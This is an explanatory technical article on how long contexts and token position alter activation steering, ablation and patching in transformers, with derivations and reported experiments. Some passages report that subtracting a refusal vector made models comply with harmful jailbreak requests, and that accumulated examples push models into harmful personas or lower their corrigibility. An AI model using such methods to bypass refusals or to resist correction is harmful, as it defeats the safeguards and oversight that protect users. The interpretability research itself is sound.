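# How context length and token position change the effects of steering, ablation and patching in transformers

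## Background: activations, attention and three ways to intervene

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Researchers can edit activations while the model runs, either to change its behaviour or to find out which part of the model causes which behaviour. For instance, an edit might make the model refuse more requests or flatter its users less. Most researchers design and tune these edits on short prompts. If a developer tunes an edit on questions of about 50 tokens, does it still have the same effect when the model works as a coding agent for an hour, opening files and running commands?

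The gap in length is large. In the real-world sessions behind *TraceDance* (2026), a system for building agent benchmarks, the context of the coding agent Claude Code averaged 62,309 tokens by the final turn. Earlier work on the mechanisms inside language models typically used prompts of 10 to 30 tokens, according to Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*

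Their own experiment gives a first, partial answer. They found a vector inside the open-weight model Qwen3-8B that controls whether a reply begins with a tool call (a request to run an outside program) or with ordinary text. On coding prompts a few hundred tokens long, like those they had extracted it from, adding the vector always produced a tool call and subtracting it always prevented one. They then applied the vector unchanged to telecom sessions from the agent benchmark τ²-Bench, with contexts of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens. There, subtracting it prevented 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it produced a call at 70.0% of the points where the model would have answered in text. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

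The drop may not be due to length, because the telecom sessions also had 16 to 43 tools instead of one, a different subject and a history of earlier calls. Adding the vector raised the model's raw score for a tool call (its logit) by an average of 19.4 in the long sessions, compared with 7.4 on the short prompts, yet it flipped fewer decisions in the long sessions. Presumably, in many of the telecom sessions where the model replied with text, it was initially much further from choosing a tool call. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how an edit at one token affects the others.

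### How information moves between tokens

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes its tokens through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps one running vector, often thousands of numbers long, called the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) summarises the standard account, in which this vector starts as the token's embedding combined with an embedding of its position. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer.

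Each layer has a feedforward block, which works on one token at a time, and a set of attention heads, which move information from token to token. Nothing else in the model does that. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified here, a head computes three shorter vectors from each token's residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The weight that token i puts on token j is

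aᵢⱼ = exp(queryᵢ · keyⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(queryᵢ · keyₘ / √d)

where d is the size of the key vectors and the sum runs over every token m from the first up to i itself. This is the softmax function. It makes every weight positive and makes the weights add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values,

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · valueⱼ

and the model adds this, after one more matrix multiplication, to the residual stream of token i.

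Suppose an attention head processes the three tokens "awful cold soup", and the scaled products of its query at "soup" with the three keys are 2.08, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 8, 1 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the tokens' values are the single numbers −5, 0 and 1, the head's output at "soup" is −4 + 0 + 0.1 = −3.9. An edit that raises the value of "awful" by 10 raises this output by 8, to 4.1, while the same edit to "cold" would raise it by only 1. Changing one token's value therefore changes the head's output at another token in proportion to the attention weight between them.

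Edits can also change keys. If the edit lowered the score of "awful" to 0, each token would get a third of the weight, and "soup" would receive a different mixture. This is an example of attention rerouting. Extra tokens add terms to the denominator, which causes attention dilution.

### What an edit can reach

A model runs in two phases, prefill and decode. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes them from the point of view of the servers that run the model. In prefill, the model processes the prompt, many tokens at a time, and stores each token's keys and values at every layer in the KV cache. In decode, it generates one token per step, using the newest token's query to attend to all the stored keys and values. Each step adds one new entry per layer to the cache, and the model does not recompute the old entries.

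Suppose someone edits the residual stream of token 20 just after layer 10. From layer 11 onwards, the model computes token 20's keys and values from the edited stream. Attention heads at later tokens use those keys and values and add the results to their own residual streams, which in turn affect the tokens after them. Token 19's activations don't change, because in every layer it attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

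An edit can also affect later tokens through the generated text. If it changes which token the model writes, that token joins the context, and the model continues to process it even after the edit is switched off. An edit after the last layer can affect later tokens only in this way, because no attention heads come after it.

Wu (2025) points out in *On representation steering* that an edit confined to prompt tokens adds essentially no computation per generated token, because the model processes the prompt once and caches the result. Coding agents also keep the cache from one step to the next. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, found that 95.7% of input tokens in their recorded sessions came from it. If a developer switches on a vector halfway through such a session, it acts only on new tokens, and the stored keys and values from the first half stay the same. But most cache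 misses in those recordings came while the agent waited for its user, who can easily take longer to reply than the cache lasts. If the server then recomputes the whole history with the vector on, and the code also edits prompt tokens, the vector acts on the earlier tokens too. The same setting could therefore produce two different interventions, depending on how long the user was away.

### Steering, ablation and patching

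To steer a model, a researcher picks a behaviour, computes a direction for it in the space of activations and adds that direction while the model generates. This is the general recipe in the overview by Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), *From Weights to Activations*. A common way to get the direction is to subtract means. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took questions with two possible answers, A and B, one of which showed the behaviour of interest. They ran each question twice, once with the letter of that answer at the end and once with the other letter, recorded the activation at the letter in one layer, and averaged the difference:

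v = mean over questions of [h(with matching letter) − h(with opposite letter)]

During generation they replaced the activation h in that layer with

h′ = h + α · v

where α is the dose. A negative dose pushes the other way. For corrigibility, here a willingness to let people change the model, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the matching answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at a dose of 1 and 0.45 at a dose of −1. Larger doses spoiled the model's open-ended writing, so the team limited the range. A full dose-response curve would run from no effect up to that breakdown. They checked utility with general-knowledge questions, on which the average probability of the right answer moved from 0.63 to somewhere between 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the behaviour and the sign of the dose. The corrigibility and utility figures both come from separate test questions and not from long conversations.

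Ablation removes something. Zero ablation sets the activation of a component to nothing, mean ablation replaces it with an average over some dataset, and projection takes out one direction and leaves the rest:

- zero: h′ = 0
- mean: h′ = average of h over the dataset
- projection: h′ = h − (h · u) u, where u is the direction scaled to length 1

Zero ablation can push a model into states it never reaches in ordinary use, as Ferrando and colleagues warn, and the resulting damage is then weak evidence of what the component normally does. Mean ablation is less disruptive, but it depends on the dataset used to compute the mean, and an average over short prompts may not be a typical activation 50,000 tokens into a transcript. Projection removes however much of the direction is present at a token, whereas steering adds the same amount everywhere. This difference will matter when contexts grow.

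An ablation's effect can depend heavily on which tokens it covers, even within a single sentence. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) projected out a "sentiment" direction while a model classified short film reviews as positive or negative. This removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy. Nearly half of that loss came from the commas alone, where the model had apparently summarized the preceding clause.

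Patching asks what an activation causes. In the example of Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the clean run has the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted run has "The Colosseum is in". The researcher then repeats the corrupted run, but copies in one component's activation from the clean run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries part of what distinguishes the two. The usual measure is the logit difference LD, the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", rescaled so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

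recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Gong and colleagues rescaled the effect of their tool-call vector in the same way, using the logit of a tool call alone. This logit averaged 25.11 on prompts to discuss some code and 32.28 on prompts to write the code. Adding the vector on the discussion prompts raised their average to 32.50, a recovery of 1.03, which is slightly more than full recovery.

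One can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that the two directions test different things. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether they are necessary for it. In either case, the two prompts normally have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. Zhang and Nanda's method of replacing words keeps the token counts equal. This makes the runs easier to compare, but it also means that a standard patching experiment holds length fixed.

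### Four kinds of length, two kinds of position

"Context length" can refer to several quantities that often differ widely, including the number of tokens in the input when the model starts to generate and the number it has generated since. In the 4,265 coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the median step had about 119,000 tokens of cached history, 875 new input tokens and 214 tokens of output. *CacheWise* (2026) reports that, with no cache shared between turns, the ratio of prefill to decode tokens is about 21 times higher for coding agents than for chatbots. So results from a steered model writing a very long essay from a one-line prompt apply to long outputs, but may not apply much to an agent that writes 200 tokens with 100,000 already in context.

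The number of turns is a third quantity. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, call long trajectories and large contexts "related but not identical". With its reasoning mode off, the model Gemma averaged 108.8 turns and about 60,000 tokens of context on a set of data-analysis tasks. Many of those turns were failed attempts to edit a file. The model Qwen, also with reasoning off, averaged 62.4 turns on the software tasks of SWE-bench Pro, but average contexts on that benchmark were larger in every set-up, at 69,000 to 80,000 tokens. Context can also shrink as turns increase, because coding agents often replace the history with a summary when a session nears the model's limit. Zhu and colleagues saw this at least once in 9.7% of sessions.

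The word "turn" also needs a definition. The average Claude Code session in *TraceDance* had 23.7 agent turns and 7.8 input turns. A person wrote 5.8 of the input turns, and the surrounding software generated the rest.

Finally, contexts differ in the amount of relevant evidence, meaning how much of the text bears on the behaviour in question. Sixty thousand tokens of server logs would probably not have the same effect on a vector against flattery as sixty thousand tokens of a user pressing the model to agree with him. Researchers can separate the effects of content and length by replacing a passage with irrelevant text of the same length. Gong and colleagues did this with the description of the available tool. Deleting the description made the model's tool calls less sensitive to the wording of the request. Replacing it with filler of equal length produced an intermediate result, and they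 concluded that both the content and the length of the description contributed.

Position has a similar ambiguity. A token has an absolute position, counted from the start of the context, and a distance to the token that the model is about to predict. In a 50-token prompt, both are small. In a 60,000-token session, an edit at the first token has the same absolute position as in the short prompt but is almost 60,000 tokens from the prediction. An edit at the last prompt token, such as the one Gong and colleagues made, is next to the first generated token however long the prompt is, but its distance from the prediction increases as the output grows. Editing every token avoids having to choose a position, but the number of edited tokens then grows with the context even though the dose per token stays the same.

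The usual choices of position date back to the first steering methods, which researchers developed on short text. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed a vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added it at a chosen place in prompts like "I hate you because". Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every position after the user's prompt. Later researchers mostly kept to a few such options. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists all prompt tokens, the last prompt token, all output tokens, or all tokens. Steering methods still generally apply a fixed edit at every generation step, according to *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026). By contrast, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds that a written instruction can shift the activations of some tokens strongly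 and barely change others. Panickssery and colleagues had suspected in 2023 that steering a smaller, better-chosen set of tokens might allow a stronger effect for the same loss of quality, but they left this for future work.

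## What the arithmetic of attention predicts as context grows

The softmax formula is simple enough to work out on paper some of what a longer context should do to an edit. Take one head at one token, and suppose that a single earlier token matters to it. That key token has a score g higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens in the context, which all have equal scores. Its attention weight is then

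a = e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

With g = 6, e^g is about 403. The key token gets a weight of 0.80 in a context of 100 tokens, 0.29 at 1,000 and 0.025 at 16,000. For its weight to be the same at 16,000 tokens as at 1,000, its lead g would have to grow by ln 16, or about 2.8.

In practice, competing tokens don't have equal scores, but the general result is similar. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if a head's highest and lowest scores over n tokens differ by at most δ, then every weight lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n. They also proved that a transformer with a finite vocabulary keeps δ below some fixed limit, so every weight must shrink towards zero as n grows.

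Dilution may hardly affect the sharpest heads at the context lengths that coding agents reach. When Gemma 2B was given a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the spread δ averaged 5.69 across its heads, close to the 6 in the example, but it ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. A head with a spread of 2.28 can't put more than 0.25% of its attention on any one token at that length. A head with a spread of 14.78 could still put 98% on one token in a context of 60,000 tokens.

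The result can also be stated in terms of entropy, −Σ a ln a, which is 0 when one token has all the weight and ln n when all tokens share it equally. *LM-Infinite* (2023) proves that if scores lie between −B and B, the entropy is at least ln n − 2B. As n grows, 2B becomes negligible relative to ln n, so the ratio of the entropy to its maximum approaches 1, as Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) show in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*. The bound on this ratio rises slowly. With B = 3, it guarantees only 38% of maximum entropy at 16,000 tokens and 57% at a million.

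The formula holds g fixed, but in practice g can fall too. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, BlockSearch, to read a collection of documents and output the code of the one that answers a query. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of 500 to 10,000, the largest about a million tokens long. In the six heads that carried the retrieval signal in one layer, the relevant document's share of attention fell from 0.82 to 0.0018, which reduced its odds by a factor of about 2,800. The 20-fold growth of the collection accounts for a factor of 20, and the remaining factor of about 140 came from the document's score falling relative to the others. The layer's output shrank by only 36%, but the part that came from the relevant document fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as other documents replaced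 it.

### Multiplying scores by log n

One remedy is to make the gaps between scores grow with the context. Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax, or SSMax, multiplies every score by s · ln n, where s is a learned number. The key token's weight becomes

a = n^(s·g) / (n^(s·g) + n − 1) ≈ 1 / (1 + n^(1 − s·g))

The weight now rises with n if s · g is above 1 and still falls if it is below 1. When Gollapudi and colleagues trained BlockSearch with this change, its accuracy on queries with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to about 17%, though the relevant document still got only 2% of the attention.

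Whether ln n is the right factor depends on how the scores are distributed. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) define N(t) as the number of tokens whose scores lie within t of the highest. They prove the critical multiplier is the largest value of ln N(t) / t over all t. If the multiplier grows more slowly than this, attention no longer separates the top tokens, and if it grows faster, nearly all the attention goes to one token. In the example with equal rivals, the critical multiplier is ln n / g, which is 1.15 at 1,000 tokens and 1.61 at 16,000. Applying it would give the key token about half the attention at either length.

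*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) derives a multiplier that grows as log n by assuming that the gaps between the top scores stay about the same size as the context grows. In the model of *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026), longer contexts put more random tokens close to the query, so the gaps shrink and the multiplier has to grow as a power of n. The growth rate also differs between real models. Hayase and Karakida found that Qwen-7B-Chat, run beyond its training length of 8,192 tokens, predicted text best when the multiplier grew as (log n) to a power between 2 and 2.5. In a small GPT model that learned its own multipliers from scratch, the power was about 0.4 to 0.5.

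The multiplier also applies to any change that an edit makes to the scores. If an edit narrows the gap between two scores by 1 and the model multiplies scores by 1.6, the gap narrows by 1.6. Two models that respond identically to an edit on short prompts could therefore respond differently on long ones.

### Attention sinks

Many heads put much of their attention on a sink, typically a token at the very start of the context. Suppose the first token's score is 10 above the ordinary tokens, while the key token's is still 6 above them. At 1,000 tokens, the sink takes 94% of the attention and the key token gets 1.7%. At 16,000, the sink takes 57% and the key token gets 1.0%, so most of the attention that goes to the extra tokens comes from the sink. The key token starts with much less attention than it did without a sink, but it loses only about two fifths of its weight instead of more than nine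 tenths.

Averaging over heads can hide this collapse. Gollapudi and colleagues examined a layer in which six of the 16 heads acted as sinks and gave the relevant document a share of 1/N at every collection size N. They excluded these heads from their measurements because including them would have masked most of the collapse in the other heads.

Some models have a sink that isn't a token. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models add a learned constant that has no value vector to the denominator of the softmax, so the weights on real tokens add up to less than 1.

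### The value path

A steering vector in the residual stream can act through a head by changing either its values or its scores. The value path is easier to work out. If an edit adds the same vector Δ to every token's value, then

new outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · (valueⱼ + Δ) = outputᵢ + Δ · Σⱼ aᵢⱼ = outputᵢ + Δ

because the weights add up to 1. In the earlier "awful cold soup" example, raising all three values by 10 raises the output by 8 + 1 + 1 = 10. The number of tokens drops out, and so does the pattern of attention. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *DISCO*, and *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) contains the same derivation. It fails for gpt-oss, where the shift is Δ times whatever share of attention the real tokens receive.

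If an edit covers only some tokens, the shift is Δ times the share of attention those tokens receive. The table gives this share for the four usual choices of position, assuming 200 generated tokens and attention spread evenly over the context.

| Edited tokens | Share after an 800-token prompt | Share after a 15,800-token prompt | Does the newest token carry the edit itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 100% | 100% | Yes |
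| All prompt tokens | 80% | 98.75% | No |
| All output tokens | 20% | 1.25% | Yes |
| Last prompt token | 0.1% | 0.006% | No |

A longer prompt weakens the value path for output-token steering and slightly strengthens it for prompt-token steering. Steering all output tokens puts the full edit in the newest token's own residual stream, however long the prompt is, and the feedforward blocks and the final prediction work directly from that stream. Only the contribution from earlier edited tokens shrinks, here by a factor of 16. Raising the dose 16-fold would restore that contribution, but it would also multiply the edit at the newest token by 16, which would probably make the text incoherent. No single dose can therefore reproduce the balance between the newest token's edit and the earlier tokens' contribution that a short prompt gives.

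Attention is rarely spread evenly across tokens. If a head attends mostly to the last few dozen tokens, an edit to those tokens would affect its output at almost full strength however long the prompt was. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) found that about 15 tokens or fewer typically held 80% of a head's attention in contexts of roughly 100 to 360 tokens. An edit's effect therefore depends more on whether it covers those few tokens than on what fraction of the context it covers.

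Sinks can reverse the trend. With the sink from the previous example, if an edit covers every token except the first, the edited tokens receive 6% of the attention at 1,000 tokens and 43% at 16,000, so the edit affects the head's output more strongly in the longer context.

By the same arithmetic, an edit can target dilution directly. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) multiplies a token's value vector by a factor m, which changes the head's output exactly as if the token's attention weight were m times larger and all other weights stayed the same. But a fixed m can offset dilution at only one length. Under even attention, m = 4 makes up for growth from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, but a context of 16,000 tokens would need m = 16.

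### The score path

Now suppose an edit adds a vector r to the query at token i, with dose α. The score of each earlier token j changes by α · (r · keyⱼ) / √d. If this change were the same for every j, the softmax would cancel it. Only differences count:

new aᵢⱼ / new aᵢₖ = (aᵢⱼ / aᵢₖ) · exp(α · r · (keyⱼ − keyₖ) / √d)

Torop et al. and Luo et al. both derive this relation. The edit moves attention towards tokens whose keys align with r and away from the rest, an effect called attention rerouting. It leaves attention unchanged only if r has the same product with every key in the context.

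How much a given change in scores matters depends on length. Suppose an edit lowers the key token's lead from 6 to 5:

| Context length | Weight at g = 6 | Weight at g = 5 | Share of its weight lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 25% |
| 404 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 46% |
| 16,000 | 0.025 | 0.009 | 63% |

The relative loss in the key token's attention weight grows with context length towards a ceiling of 1 − 1/e, or 63%, while the absolute loss peaks at an intermediate length, around where the key token and its rivals split the attention evenly. The right measure depends on what the model does with the head's output. If later layers need the key token's value to exceed some threshold, a head that worked at 16,000 tokens with a weight of 0.025 may fail at 0.009, while a drop from 0.80 to 0.60 in a short prompt may not change the answer. This would be a reason to expect more damage to utility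 in long contexts. Luo and colleagues measured such losses on inputs of up to 16,000 tokens and built a projection method to limit the rerouting.

### Rotary position encoding

The score formula so far leaves out token position. Most current open-weight models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its token's position before multiplying them. The score then depends on position only through the distance between the two tokens. If R is the rotation for the distance between tokens i and j, the score is queryᵢ · R keyⱼ, divided by √d as before.

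A steering vector added to the residual stream of both tokens changes the query by some vector p and the key by some vector c. The product expands into four terms:

(queryᵢ + p) · R(keyⱼ + c) = queryᵢ · R keyⱼ + p · R keyⱼ + queryᵢ · R c + p · R c

- queryᵢ · R keyⱼ is the original score. It depends on the content of both tokens and on their distance.
- p · R keyⱼ is the effect of the edited query. It depends on the content of token j and on distance.
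- queryᵢ · R c is the effect of the edited key. Among the earlier tokens j, it varies only with distance.
- p · R c is the product of the two edits. It depends on distance alone, whatever the text says, and it grows with the square of the dose.

Without rotary encoding, R disappears, and both terms that contain c become the same for every edited token. If the edit covers the whole context, the softmax cancels them. This is why Torop and colleagues could prove that adding one vector to all keys has no effect. They left rotary encoding out of the derivation and wrote that their arguments extend to it with minor modifications. For keys, that is true only if the vector is added after the rotation. An edit to the residual stream always comes before the rotation, so the terms with c vary with distance and shift the head's attention towards tokens at some distances and away from others.

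This tilt may be hard to see on short prompts. Rotary encoding splits the query and key into pairs of coordinates and turns each pair at its own speed. A slow pair might turn by 0.0001 radians per token. Across a 50-token prompt its angle changes by 0.005 radians, so its contribution to p · R c is nearly constant and cancels. Across 16,000 tokens the angle changes by 1.6 radians, about a quarter turn, which is enough to take a contribution from its maximum to zero. Faster pairs already turn noticeably within 50 tokens, so a short test would show some of the tilt but miss the part from slow pairs.

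When an edit covers only some of the tokens, the terms with c don't cancel even without rotary encoding, because unedited tokens lack them. Suppose these terms add 1 to the score of each of the 200 edited output tokens in the earlier example. The edited tokens' share of attention rises from 20% to 40% after the short prompt, and from 1.25% to 3.3% after the long one. The score path can therefore offset some of the dilution in the value path, or add to it if the extra score is negative.

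### Which path carries the effect

Steering the residual stream acts through both paths at once. To separate them, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, held one fixed while steering Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They used a refusal vector, the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding it at one layer to every prompt token and every generated token made the models refuse 100 harmless requests from the Alpaca dataset. Subtracting it made them comply with most of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench.

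For each generated token, they first ran the model without steering and saved every head's attention weights. Then they ran it with steering on the same text, replacing the attention weights at every layer with the saved ones. The steering vector could therefore change the values each head combined, but not the weights it gave them.

Freezing the attention weights reduced the steering effect by an average of 8.83 percentage points, about a tenth of the full effect. The six drops behind this average ranged from 3 points for Gemma on harmless requests to 15 for Llama on harmful ones. Freezing the values reduced the effect by 64 points. Removing only the vector's direct contribution to the values reduced it by 47, and removing its direct contribution to the feedforward blocks reduced it by 45. So refusal steering in these models works mostly by changing the values and the feedforward computation,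 and changes to the attention weights play a small part.

Steering can change a model's behaviour through the attention scores alone. Torop and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards corrigible answers and had another model rate them from 1 to 4. Editing only the queries raised the average rating from 1.94 to 3.29, while editing only the values raised it to 2.93. But query edits were much less effective than value edits at making open-ended answers truthful. The team suggests that query steering works best when the prompt already contains the relevant material, such as the answer options in a multiple-choice question, because it can only redirect attention to what is there.

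The 8.83% comes from short prompts and should not be read as a figure for long contexts. Alpaca and JailbreakBench requests are mostly a sentence or two. In prompts that short, an important token can keep most of its weight after a moderate change in scores, as in the 100-token row above, so freezing the weights prevents little change. Cheng and colleagues also edited every token, which is the only choice that keeps the value path at full strength at any length. If they had steered only the output after a 15,800-token prompt, earlier edited tokens would have contributed much less through the values, and the balance between the paths might have been different.

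The test also gives little evidence about whether rerouting damages an agent's other work, because refusing a one-sentence request doesn't require finding a particular line in a long file. A model could keep refusing while losing track of the file it is supposed to edit. Running the same freeze on long transcripts, and scoring utility as well as refusal, would address both problems.

### What the derivations leave out

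The formulas above describe one head in one layer and omit the normalisation that comes before it. Most current models divide each token's residual stream by its root-mean-square size before computing queries, keys and values. A vector of length 10 added at right angles to a stream of length 50 makes up about a fifth of the length after normalisation, but only a twentieth if the stream has length 200. The same dose therefore shifts the values of different tokens by different amounts, and the head's output moves by the weighted average of those shifts. Cheng and colleagues include this step in their version of the value-path derivation. The direction of the shift is the same for any input, but its size depends on the text. If the typical size of the residual stream changes along a transcript, the effective dose changes too, even when the edit covers every token.

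A shift that affects only the values in one layer can change the attention scores in the next. The gap between the 64 points for freezing all values and the 47 for removing only the direct contribution suggests that a good part of the effect is indirect in this way. Not all of the indirect effects help, and at least one head in Gemma 2 2B counteracted the steering.

Training also matters because it determines the gaps between scores. A model trained on long inputs can learn larger gaps, or heads that ignore most of the context, and then a fixed g taken from short prompts is a poor guide to its behavior. Gollapudi and colleagues compared BlockSearch with MSA-4B, a model about seven times larger and trained for very long contexts. The two did about equally well with 1,000 documents. With 10,000, MSA-4B found the right document for 16.0% of queries, against 0.2% for BlockSearch, though MSA-4B's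 larger size may explain some of that difference.

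## A Bayesian model of steering against accumulated context

The attention formulas treat added text as competition for attention weight, whatever its content. But text can also push a model towards or away from the behaviour that a steering vector targets. If an assistant has given in to its user fifty times, the context contains fifty examples of giving in, and a vector against flattery has to counteract them all. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposed a formula that uses the dose of steering and the number of examples in the context to predict how likely a model is to show a behaviour.

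### Prior and evidence

The formula uses log odds. If p is the probability of the behaviour, its log odds are log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 2 at 88% and 6 at 99.75%, and likewise −2 at 12% and −6 at 0.25%. With log odds, Bayes' rule becomes addition, so the log odds of a hypothesis after some evidence equal its log odds before the evidence (the prior) plus a term for how much better the evidence fits the hypothesis than its opposite. Here the hypothesis is that the speaker has a certain trait, and the evidence is the earlier questions and answers in the context.

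Suppose all N examples fit the trait. If each counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Earlier studies of long prompts had found diminishing returns, so the team let the n-th example add A · n^(−α). The total is then roughly

A · 1^(−α) + A · 2^(−α) + … + A · N^(−α) ≈ A / (1 − α) · N^(1−α) = γ · N^(1−α)

For steering, they assume that the model represents the trait linearly, so that the log odds are w · h plus a constant, where h is the activation and w a fixed set of weights. Adding m times the steering vector v gives

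w · (h + m · v) = w · h + m · (w · v)

The extra term is the same whatever the text, so steering acts like a change to the prior. Writing a for w · v, the full formula is

log odds = a · m + b + γ · N^(1−α)

- m is the dose. (Earlier formulas called it α, which is now the exponent.)
- N is the number of examples in the context that fit the behaviour.
- a is the change in log odds per unit of dose.
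- b is the log odds with no steering and no examples. It is negative for behaviour that the model normally avoids.
- γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly returns diminish.

The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N*(m) = [−(a · m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

If a · m + b is already positive, the model favours the behaviour without any examples.

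Take a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. These values are illustrative and don't come from any real model.

| Dose m | Crossover N* | Probability with no examples | With 36 examples | With 144 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 64 | 0.03% | 12% | 98.2% |
| 0 | 36 | 0.25% | 50% | 99.75% |
| 1 | 16 | 1.8% | 88% | 99.97% |

Going from a dose of −1 to a dose of 1 raises the log odds by 4 in every column. This changes the probability by 76 percentage points with 36 examples, but by less than 2 with no examples or with 144. A vector that seems to do nothing in a long context may therefore still be shifting the log odds by the same amount, but from a starting point too far from zero for the probability to change much. A researcher who records only how often the behaviour occurs can't distinguish this from attention dilution. The tool-call vector of Gong and colleagues, which flipped fewer decisions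 in long sessions, may be an example.

The formula also gives the dose that exactly cancels the evidence in the context:

m = −(γ / a) · N^(1−α)

With the illustrative values, this is −3 for 36 examples and −6 for 144. Quadrupling the examples doubles the dose. Keeping the behaviour just below 50% takes a smaller dose, −3 for 144 examples and −7 for 400, but this dose also grows without limit. A fixed dose therefore delays the crossover but does not prevent it, provided examples of the same kind keep accumulating in the context.

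### The persona experiment

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula with sets of 1,000 questions, each asking whether the model would make a given statement. Each set targets one trait: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, or the belief that life has no meaning. The answer that matches the trait is "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model can't match a persona by always giving the same answer.

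They put between 0 and 128 questions and their persona-matching answers in the context, then measured the probability of the matching answer to a new question. They combined 25 context sizes with 29 doses, apparently those between −3 and 3, and averaged over 100 random contexts for each combination. They then fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α to the resulting 725 averages for each trait. In Llama 3.1 8B, the main model, they added the vector at layer 12, where it had the strongest effect in a preliminary test.

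Predictions for doses left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, averaged over the five traits. Predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97. These correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and both were 0.97 in Gemma 2 9B. The formula also fitted Llama 3.1 70B (0.98), which took on the personas after only a few examples. The fit was a little looser for traits the models already tend to show, such as an interest in science (0.87). As the formula implies, steering made little difference in the largest contexts, where the matching answer was close to certain at nearly every dose.

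These correlations are weaker evidence about length than they look. Each test left out a few neighbouring doses but kept every context size in the fit, so the formula only had to interpolate between doses at lengths already included in the fit. No test fitted it to contexts of up to 32 examples and then predicted the result at 128. The examples are also short, so 128 of them probably total several thousand tokens, far fewer than a typical coding session. The fit uses averages over 100 contexts, so the crossover in a single conversation could come well before or after the predicted one.

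The formula holds only if *a* stays constant as the context grows. The arithmetic of attention keeps it constant on the value path when an edit covers every token. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering in the persona experiment was active the whole time the model processed the examples. An edit to only the last prompt token or only the output might have an effect that shrinks as the prompt gets longer.

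### Vectors extracted from many-example prompts

If examples and steering both move the same log odds, a vector extracted from a prompt full of examples might be especially strong. Bigelow and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and the psychopathy questions. They placed up to 128 examples before the question whose two answers they compared, and computed the vector as usual.

Adding the first example sharply increased the vector's length (its norm) and abruptly changed its direction. The norm then grew slowly in most layers as more examples were added. With all vectors rescaled to the same norm, those from many-example prompts had a weaker effect than the one from a single question, though the effect grew slightly with the number of examples.

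The team did not explain this. Once the context contains examples, the difference between the two answers may partly reflect whether an answer continues the pattern, not just the trait itself. A different direction isn't necessarily worse, though. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) extracted vectors for 36 behaviours from seven kinds of prompt, some with five examples. The vectors from different kinds of prompt pointed in different directions but steered Llama 2 7B Chat about equally well.

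More examples do help when the model can only learn the task from them. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that in a small transformer trained on linear regression, the vector for a task improved steadily as the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 50. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that in language models given prompts with 3 to 10 examples, vectors for simple tasks such as naming a country's capital are close to a weighted sum of one vector per example. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) found that the direction of these vectors also settles quickly in Llama 2 7B, with each added example changing it less as the number of examples rose from 4 to 10. Unlike these tasks, a persona question already contains a statement typical of the trait, so further examples may add little.

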